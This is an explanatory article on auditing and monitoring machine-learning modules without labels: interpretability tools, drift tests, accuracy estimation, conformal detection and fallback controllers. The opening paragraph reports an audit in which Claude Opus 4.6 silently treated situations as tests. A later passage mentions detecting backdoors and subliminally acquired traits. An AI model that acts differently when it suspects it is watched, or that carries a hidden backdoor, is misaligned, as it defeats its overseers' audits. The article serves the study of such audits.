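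Anthropic has tested a different label-free tool in a real audit. Its natural language autoencoders turn a model's activations into readable sentences. On the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers report that in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these sentences showed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning it. The team checked its findings with independent methods. AI agents with the tool also outperformed the baselines on a benchmark that involves investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and they could succeed without access to the model's training data.

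### Splitting activity into concepts

Sparse autoencoders look for concepts inside a network instead of testing for one concept at a time. They address an old problem in interpretability research, that a single neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things. Given the activations a from one layer, the autoencoder computes

fⱼ = max(0, wⱼ · a + bⱼ) and â = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,

where each fⱼ is the strength of a candidate concept, or feature, and dⱼ is a vector of length 1 that represents it. There are usually far more features than neurons. Training minimises

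‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ,

so the features have to rebuild the activations accurately while as few as possible are active. A person or another model then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a name.

An autoencoder's training objective can hide a concept that the network uses. Suppose the insurer's model represents a neck injury as i + n and a back injury as i + b, where i stands for "injury" and the three vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. An autoencoder with separate features for i, n and b can rebuild both claims perfectly, and so can one with a feature for "neck injury" and another for "back injury". The first needs a total feature strength of 2 for each claim, while the second needs √2 (about 1.41). Training favours the lower total, so it favours the second autoencoder, and an auditor who searches that one for a general "injury" feature won't find it.

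The random seed used in training also affects which features an autoencoder learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in the seed. Those with about 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. Features also varied with the seed in tests on three language models, with two datasets and several autoencoder designs. The newer TopK design, which keeps only the strongest features for each input, depended more on the seed than the older design with the penalty described above. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that even autoencoders that behave alike can contain different features.

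Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a network's activity, but not a complete list of what the network uses. The features can still be used for exploration. If a revealing feature had an independent 30% chance of appearing in each run, five runs would find it 83% of the time, and the other 17% of the time they would all miss it without the auditor knowing.

If sparse autoencoders had found the network's true concepts, classifiers built on their features should need fewer labels and cope better with wrong ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) tested this by comparing such classifiers with simple ones trained on the raw activations. The autoencoder-based classifiers did better on some tasks but had no consistent advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports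 that attempts to use the features for work such as lie detection also generally did no better than simpler methods. It adds that features turned out to be vaguer than their names. One that researchers had labelled "God" could respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text unrelated to religion.

In a 2025 paper cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues sensibly recommend using sparse autoencoders "to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts". An insurer that suspects that its model responds to postcodes has postcodes on file and can train a classifier on them directly. The autoencoder is more useful when the insurer doesn't know what to suspect.

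### Reading the neurons themselves

In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al.) showed that neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Late that year, several teams argued that researchers had given up on individual neurons too early. Neurons have an advantage for auditors because they are fixed parts of the model, so two auditors who examine the same model see the same neurons. If each auditor trained an autoencoder instead, they could get different features.

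In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made the boldest claim, estimating in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A well-known neuron in an image model that seemed to respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars turns out to respond to V-shapes.

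In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI judged only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures aren't directly comparable because the models, tools and criteria all changed. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of neurons in the older model, GPT-2 XL, have one main meaning, based on a random sample of 500. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and how many weak activations are included. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition of a single meaning is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

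A description of a neuron should be tested on new examples, because it is easy to find a common thread in examples you have already seen. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, run at Goodfire on a newer Qwen model. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. This is strong evidence that the descriptions are meaningful, but a judge with that accuracy could still be wrong about most of the passages it picks out. If a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000 and the judge errs 5% of the time in each direction, only about 2% of those passages will actually activate the neuron.

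Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. So on ordinary text, the model's predictions depend mostly on the strong activations, which are the easiest to describe. But an average over ordinary text is weak evidence about rare inputs, such as those that trigger a backdoor.

Anthropic's contribution is to examine what each neuron adds to the model's computation as well as what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An automated description based only on what activates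 the neuron doesn't mention the name. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so repairing a single suspicious neuron may not remove a fault.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tests practical uses of neurons chosen without labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, including backdoors and traits acquired through subliminal learning. The auditor compared each neuron with its counterpart in the model before fine-tuning. This requires a copy of the original model, and might not reveal a backdoor that the original already contained.

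### Finding faults and ruling them out

All these tools are useful for suggesting what to check. A wrong suggestion can do little harm if somebody tests it, and testing often takes little effort. If a feature suggests that the insurer's encoder responds to the layout of the claim form, a metamorphic test can confirm or refute this without labels. Similarly, when BiLRP was applied to PubMedCLIP, it highlighted marks that a person then had to recognise as medically irrelevant. Shone and Dunlap use another method, the J-lens, to read what neurons contribute. The anonymous reviewer in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* wants to use it in auditing Google's Gemini models, largely to generate hypotheses.

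Certifying that a fault is absent is much harder. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nanda's main objection to the neuron results is that understanding some of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture. Two neurons that look harmless might do something harmful in combination. GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs.

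A clean audit is stronger evidence when the tool is more likely to find a fault that exists. Auditors can estimate that likelihood by planting known faults in copies of the module. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the insurer's encoder has a serious fault, and the tool finds 60% of planted faults without raising false alarms. A clean audit then lowers the chance of a fault to 0.08 / 0.88, or about 9%. If the tool finds only 10% of planted faults, a clean audit lowers it only to about 18%. Both figures assume that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, which is least likely when somebody has hidden the fault on purpose.

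## Monitoring a module in operation

A module that passed its audit can start to fail later, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or fraudsters change their methods. A runtime monitor checks for such problems while the system operates. It can raise an alarm or hand over to a fallback, such as a simpler program or a human reviewer.

The invented insurer could use a monitor to check every month whether its anomaly scores have changed. The monitor would work in four steps:

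1. Observe. It collects the scores of this month's 100,000 claims and of 100,000 claims from a reference month in which the detector worked well.
2. Compute a statistic. For every possible score t, it compares the share of claims at or below t in the two months. The largest difference is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

   D = maxₜ |F_new(t) − F_ref(t)|.

3. Compare the statistic with a limit. If nothing had changed, D would exceed 0.0061 only about 5% of the time, so the monitor raises an alarm above that value.
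4. Respond. An engineer looks for the cause. In the meantime the insurer could return to an older version of the encoder or check more claims by hand.

The insurer should plan its response before the first alarm, because an alarm is useless if nobody has the authority to act on it.

### What drift tests detect and miss

This monitor tests for drift (distribution shift), and with so much data it is extremely sensitive. If a hailstorm brings in many routine claims and the share with low scores rises by one percentage point, the monitor raises an alarm, even if the detector still separates fraud from honest claims as well as before.

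Drift tests can also compare raw inputs or an encoder's representations. Testing each of 300 coordinates separately at the 5% level would produce about 15 false alarms a month even if nothing had changed. A common alternative is to train a classifier to distinguish this month's representations from the reference month's. If it does better than chance on claims it wasn't trained on, the distribution has shifted. But no test on representations can detect a change that the encoder discards.

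Teams rely on drift measures because correct labels arrive late or never. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that these measures correlate only weakly with losses in performance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of this. The study gave each monitor 50 unlabelled cases from a setting where a classifier performs worse than before. The monitors allowed false alarms 10% of the time, so a detection rate near 10% is no better than chance.

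| Monitor (share of harmful shifts detected) | Heart patients, other hospitals | New photos (CIFAR-10.1) | Tissue, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the classifier's outputs (BBSD) | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Trains a classifier to separate old and new data | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Measures a learned distance between old and new data | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

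CIFAR-10.1 differs from CIFAR-10 only in subtle details of how researchers assembled it. Classifiers do worse on it, but the tests in the first three rows detected almost no drift.

Detectron and D3M, the team's own method, measure disagreement between classifiers. The idea is that plausible predictions agree on familiar cases and diverge where the training data gives little guidance. D3M gives the classifier's last layer a probability distribution over its outputs and samples many slightly different sets of predictions from it. Before deployment, it does this for repeated batches of ordinary cases and records, for each batch, the highest share of cases on which any sample disagrees with the main classifier. In operation it does the same with new cases and raises an alarm if the disagreement is higher than 90% of the recorded values.

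This made D3M less sensitive to harmless change. A model trained on hospital records from before 2018 predicted deaths within 14 days almost as well in later years, and D3M raised few false alarms on those later records compared with the other methods. However, its results varied widely on small batches. Its detection rate for heart patients was 69%, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs.

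None of these monitors can detect a change that affects only which decision is correct. Suppose a garage keeps submitting the same kinds of invoices and photos but stops doing the repairs. The insurer should now investigate claims that it used to be right to pay. But the claims look the same as before, so any statistic computed from them, including the disagreement between classifiers, stays the same.

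### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Some methods try to estimate the error rate itself without labels. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, assume that each input has three parts, or views, that are independent of each other once the correct label is known. For a car insurance claim, the parts might be the repair invoice, the photos and the police report. The assumption then requires that a misleading photo not make a misleading invoice more likely, either among fraudulent claims or among honest ones.

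A simplified case shows why this helps. Suppose three classifiers each judge a claim from one part, and each is as accurate on honest claims as on fraudulent ones. Let aᵢ be the accuracy of classifier i. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

Aᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ), which means that 2Aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1).

The three pairs of classifiers give three equations for three unknown accuracies, and

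(2a₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1).

If the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of claims, then (2a₁ − 1)² is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64. So 2a₁ − 1 is 0.8, and the first classifier is 90% accurate. The other two are 80% and 70% accurate. With only two classifiers, there would be one equation for two unknown accuracies.

Steinhardt and Liang extended this idea to any number of classes and to errors measured on a continuous scale. Let h₁, h₂ and h₃ be the lists of scores that the three parts give to the possible classes. Independence implies that

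E[h₁ ⊗ h₂ ⊗ h₃] = Σⱼ πⱼ m₁ⱼ ⊗ m₂ⱼ ⊗ m₃ⱼ,

where πⱼ is the frequency of class j, mᵥⱼ is the average of hᵥ when the correct class is j, and ⊗ forms all products of entries from the three lists. The left side needs no labels. Solving the equation for the averages and frequencies gives the error rate, even if the new data is very different from the training data.

The solution leaves one ambiguity. In the example, 2a₁ − 1 could also be −0.8, which would make the classifiers 10%, 20% and 30% accurate. Unlabelled data can't rule this out, because swapping the names "honest" and "fraudulent" changes nothing the insurer observes. The method therefore gives the more favourable answer.

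The independence assumption is a bigger problem in practice. If three classifiers are each 70% accurate but always make the same mistakes, they agree on every claim, and the formula estimates each one's accuracy at 100%. Classifiers built on a shared encoder are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to estimate a classifier's error rate on new, unlabelled data. The method needs only one classifier, but it requires labelled data from before deployment. It finds a confidence threshold t such that the share of labelled cases with confidence below t equals the classifier's error rate on those cases. The estimate is then the share of new cases with confidence below t.

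Suppose a diagnostic classifier gets 100 of 1,000 labelled scans wrong, and its 100 least confident answers have a confidence below 0.72. If 180 of 1,000 scans from a new hospital fall below 0.72, the estimated error rate there is 18%, although those 180 scans are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

On new versions of ImageNet, a variant of the method that measures confidence by entropy (how spread out the predicted probabilities are) was off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for averaging the classifier's confidence. The method did worse when familiar categories contained unfamiliar kinds, as would happen if a classifier learned to recognise dogs from some breeds and was then shown others. In one such test the average error rose from 4.2 points to 11.4, and in another it reached 18.3.

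Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can work for every kind of shift. Without further assumptions, an arbitrary classifier's accuracy can be determined only if the available information also determines how likely each label is for every input. Unlabelled data alone doesn't provide this, as the garage example shows.

The same unlabelled data can support two estimates under two reasonable assumptions. Suppose a bank flags every loan application in which the stated income doesn't match the bank's records. In the first month, it has labels for all 1,000 applications, of which 200 are fraudulent, and it flags 240. In the second month, it has no labels and flags 450.

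| Month and explanation (invented) | Fraud flagged | Honest flagged | Fraud missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 160 | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Second month, if mismatches became more common | 300 | 150 | 29 | 179 |
| Second month, if fraud became more common | 400 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

If mismatches have become more common but are as likely to indicate fraud as before, two thirds of the flagged applications are still fraudulent. If fraud has become more common but looks the same as before, the rule still flags 80% of fraudulent applications and 10% of honest ones. The bank can't tell from the 450 flags which explanation is right, although the second implies more than three times as much missed fraud as the first.

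More unlabelled data doesn't help because, according to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), it gives a more precise picture of the inputs but can't show how the labels depend on them. Guarantees require an assumption that links the old data to the new, such as either of the bank's two explanations. Some error bounds depend on how well a single classifier could fit both the old and the new labels, but according to *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), this generally can't be estimated without new labels.

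Estimates can still be useful where the assumptions roughly hold. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that most of its estimates of a detector's error rate were within ten percentage points of the true rate. Estimates this accurate can reveal a collapse in performance but could easily miss a rise in the error rate from 2% to 5%.

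### Conformal anomaly detection

Conformal anomaly detection has a more modest aim, which is to control how often a detector flags normal cases. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the standard version. The developer trains a detector on some normal cases and uses it to score n others, the calibration set. A new case with score S then gets the p-value

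p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above S) / (n + 1),

and the monitor flags it if p is at most a chosen level α.

With 99 calibration claims and α = 0.05, a new claim that scores higher than all 99 has a p-value of 1/100, or 0.01, and the monitor flags it. If four calibration claims score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 5/100, or 0.05, and the monitor still flags it. If five do, the p-value is 0.06, so the monitor doesn't flag the claim and the insurer pays it.

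The guarantee holds because an honest new claim from the same source as the calibration claims is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. The chance that it ranks in the top five is therefore at most 5%, however complicated the detector is. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the cases wouldn't change their joint distribution.

The argument involves only normal cases, so it does not limit how much fraud the monitor misses. It would hold even for a detector that assigned scores at random, which at the 5% level would miss 95% of fraud. How much fraud the monitor catches depends on the quality of the score, so the monitor has all the weaknesses of anomaly scores.

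The calibration set also has to be clean. If one of the 99 claims is an undetected fraud with an extreme score, every new claim with a lower score gets a p-value of at least 0.02. A monitor with α = 0.01 would then miss nearly all fraud. Even with clean data, the lowest possible p-value with 99 claims is 0.01, so a monitor with a lower α would never flag anything.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the limit on the false positive rate holds only on average over all the calibration sets that might have been drawn. The insurer has only one set, so its own rate may exceed 5%. With 99 cases, roughly one set in ten would give a long-run rate above 8%. The researchers also developed stricter p-values that keep the rate within its limit for, say, 90% of calibration sets, although a monitor that uses them may catch fewer anomalies.

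A 5% level would be impractical for the insurer in any case, because 5% of its 99,000 honest claims is 4,950 a month and its investigators can open only 3,000 files. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cases. It sorts the p-values of all m cases, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the k cases with the smallest p-values. To flag 1,000 of 100,000 claims with α = 20%, the insurer would need 1,000 p-values of 0.002 or less, which requires at least 499 calibration claims. In a demonstration on a public dataset with the same α, Hennhöfer and colleagues caught 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of the flags were false. If fraudulent claims look much like honest ones, the insurer's detector would flag far fewer claims at this level, or none.

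Exchangeability fails when conditions change or when each reading depends on the one before. For such time series, *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) proposes a version of conformal anomaly detection that adapts to shifts. The failure can also help detect a change. *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (2025) notes that conformal p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 while the data is exchangeable, and should depart from that pattern after a change.

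In the factory where better image resizing lowered every anomaly score, a monitor that checks only for small p-values would have raised fewer alarms, because lower scores mean higher p-values. A monitor that also checks whether small p-values have become too rare could have detected the change without any labelled defects.

### Handing control to a simpler system

A drone or a spacecraft can't always wait for an engineer to investigate an alarm. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) traces the usual solution to the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001. In this design, a complex, unverified component normally controls the system. A decision module checks whether the system is approaching the edge of its safe range and, if so, hands control to a simpler, verified controller. Aerospace engineers call this approach runtime assurance.

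The decision module must switch to the simpler backup controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose a drone flies at 10 metres per second and its backup controller can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The drone needs 10 metres to stop, so the module must switch before the drone comes within 10 metres of an obstacle. If the drone measures the distance correctly and the braking figure is right, the complex component cannot cause a crash, however badly it performs.

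The ECSS space handbook describes a monitor called a safety cage, a set of rules that block every path to a catastrophic state. A rule can either prevent a change, such as a pressure increase beyond what a pipe can bear, or force one, such as a shutdown. In the handbook's example, a machine-learning model estimates a lunar lander's height so that the lander can fire its engines in time. Firing too late would destroy the lander, whereas firing too early mostly wastes fuel, so a conventional algorithm also estimates the height. If the estimates differ, the cage checks whether the current input resembles the model's training data to determine which estimate to use, and it can give the conventional algorithm more weight near the surface.

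ECSS warns that a cage can be too tight to let the model do its job or too loose to stop its errors. Switching can also take a system through unsafe states on the way to a safe one. ECSS advises, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML", because a second learned model may fail in ways nobody anticipated. Grosvenor and colleagues reject a model's own confidence as an independent check, since the model can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions.

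### Rules and unsupervised detectors on a drone

A drone study offers a test of this advice. *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (Tan, Minn and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor called RADD, which has two parts. The first is a set of 44 rules, such as the normal range of the throttle during take-off. An algorithm found most of them by searching flight logs for patterns that held in each phase of a flight, and drone experts supplied others. The second is a set of five unsupervised models, including k-means. RADD reports an anomaly if the drone breaks a rule or if most of the models classify a log entry as abnormal.

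The table shows the share of log entries during each simulated fault that RADD and its two parts flagged.

| Fault | Rules alone | Unsupervised models alone | RADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong wind, mission failed | 99.40% | 75.07% | 99.40% |
| Moderate wind, mission completed | 96.93% | 1.17% | 96.93% |
| Weakened actuator | 28.08% | 64.25% | 68.08% |
| Roll sensor stuck at its maximum | 100% | 100% | 100% |
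| Barometer stuck at zero | 100% | 2.52% | 100% |
| Engine shut off, crash | 98.64% | 91.89% | 98.64% |
| Average | 87.18% | 55.82% | 93.84% |

The rules detected most of the faults. The unsupervised models almost completely missed the moderate wind, probably because it shook the drone so steadily that the readings still formed regular clusters. They missed the broken barometer for a similar reason, since its reading stayed at zero and never changed suddenly. A rule requiring the barometer's status to be 1 caught every entry with this fault.

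But the rules caught only 28.08% of the entries with a weakened actuator. The actuator ran at 70% of capacity, which made the flight slightly unstable without breaking most of the rules. The unsupervised models improved on the rules only for this fault, and that improvement accounts for the whole rise in the average from 87.18% to 93.84%. This is a good argument for adding an unsupervised detector to a set of rules and against relying on the detector alone.

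RADD flagged 2.33% of entries on normal flights. Most of these flags were isolated, so Tan and colleagues suggest alerting the operator only after several in a row. On a small computer of the kind that can fly a drone, RADD took about 1.3 seconds per entry, and one of its five models took up almost all of that time. A drone travelling at 10 metres per second would cover 13 metres in that time, more than the 10 metres it needs to stop. Waiting for several flags would add to this delay. All the faults were simulated, and several were extreme, so detection rates for real faults could be lower.

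A second drone study shows that unusual and unsafe behaviour differ in flight too. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) simulated about 5,000 flights around obstacles. Their monitor is an autoencoder trained to reproduce normal control signals, so signals it reproduces badly count as erratic. It detected up to 93% of erratic behaviour, and up to 96% of its alarms were correct. It detected at most 87% of unsafe states, and at most 74% of those alarms were correct. Depending on the dataset, 11–36% of unsafe states followed no significant sign of erratic control, so monitoring control signals more closely would not have prevented them.

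### Decisions without a safe state

A drone can often land or hover when its monitor raises an alarm, but a credit or benefit system has no equivalent safe fallback. If the insurer's monitor raises an alarm, paying every claim would reward fraud, rejecting every claim would punish honest customers, and the investigators can open only 3% of the files. A benefit office that suspends payments while it investigates may leave people unable to pay their rent.

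The safe range is also harder to measure. A drone's sensors can measure its distance from an obstacle, but a benefit system has no comparable measurement of how close it is to refusing the wrong person. Fixed limits can still help. For example, the insurer could forbid automatic rejections and require a person to approve any payment above $50,000. But most wrong decisions would fall within such limits, so people would have to check the cases to find them.

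Random labelled review measures the system's errors directly. Reviewers determine the correct decision for a random sample of cases, including those the system did not flag as suspicious. For example, an inspector who visits a garage can discover that it has stopped doing repairs, even if the statistics on its insurance claims have not changed. Because fraud is rare, the sample must be large to measure missed fraud precisely.

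Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, make a small sample go further with a second model that guesses the missing labels. In its basic form, their estimate of the error rate is

An operator can estimate a module's error rate by using guessed labels to calculate the rate on unlabelled cases, then adding a correction for errors in the guesses. The correction is the true error rate on labelled cases minus the error rate calculated from guessed labels for those same cases.

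Suppose the guesses give an error rate of 4% for a benefit system's decisions on 10,000 unlabelled cases. On 200 reviewed cases, the guesses give an error rate of 5%, but the reviewers find 7%. Adding this difference of two percentage points to the 4% gives an estimate of 6%. Bad guesses make the estimate less precise, but it is still correct on average if the reviewed cases are a random sample.

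The monitor then computes an upper bound U₀ on the error rate at launch and a lower bound Lₜ on the average error rate since then. It raises an alarm when

Lₜ > U₀ + ε,

where ε is the increase that the operator will tolerate. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit set in advance, however long the monitor runs and however the data shifts.

In a test by Zhang and colleagues, noise gradually degraded the pictures that an image classifier received. The monitor got one labelled and 15 unlabelled pictures at each step, and the probability of a false alarm was limited to 25%. The true average error rate rose above the tolerated level at step 600. The monitor raised its alarm at about step 760, a version using only the labelled pictures did so at about step 800, and a monitor with no labels raised no alarm during the test. A few labels therefore made a large difference.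 Adding the unlabelled pictures brought the alarm forward by only about 40 steps, and the remaining delay of about 160 steps would mean many wrong decisions in a benefit system.

An appeal can correct an individual decision, but successful appeals are a poor measure of the error rate. If 10% of 1,000 wrongly refused applicants appeal and 60% of them win, the agency records only 60 mistakes. The figures leave out people who don't know they can appeal or can't afford to wait for the result. Nobody appeals against a payment they shouldn't have received, so only random review can reveal those mistakes.

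Appeals depend on reasons that people can dispute. In a small study by Tan and colleagues, 18 of 20 students could identify what was wrong with a drone when they saw which rules it had broken, compared with three of those who saw only the raw data. An applicant who learns that two income figures don't match can send in a payslip, but can do little about an anomaly score of 7.3. Whoever hears the appeal should decide without seeing that score, because a reviewer who defers to it will repeat the detector's mistakes.
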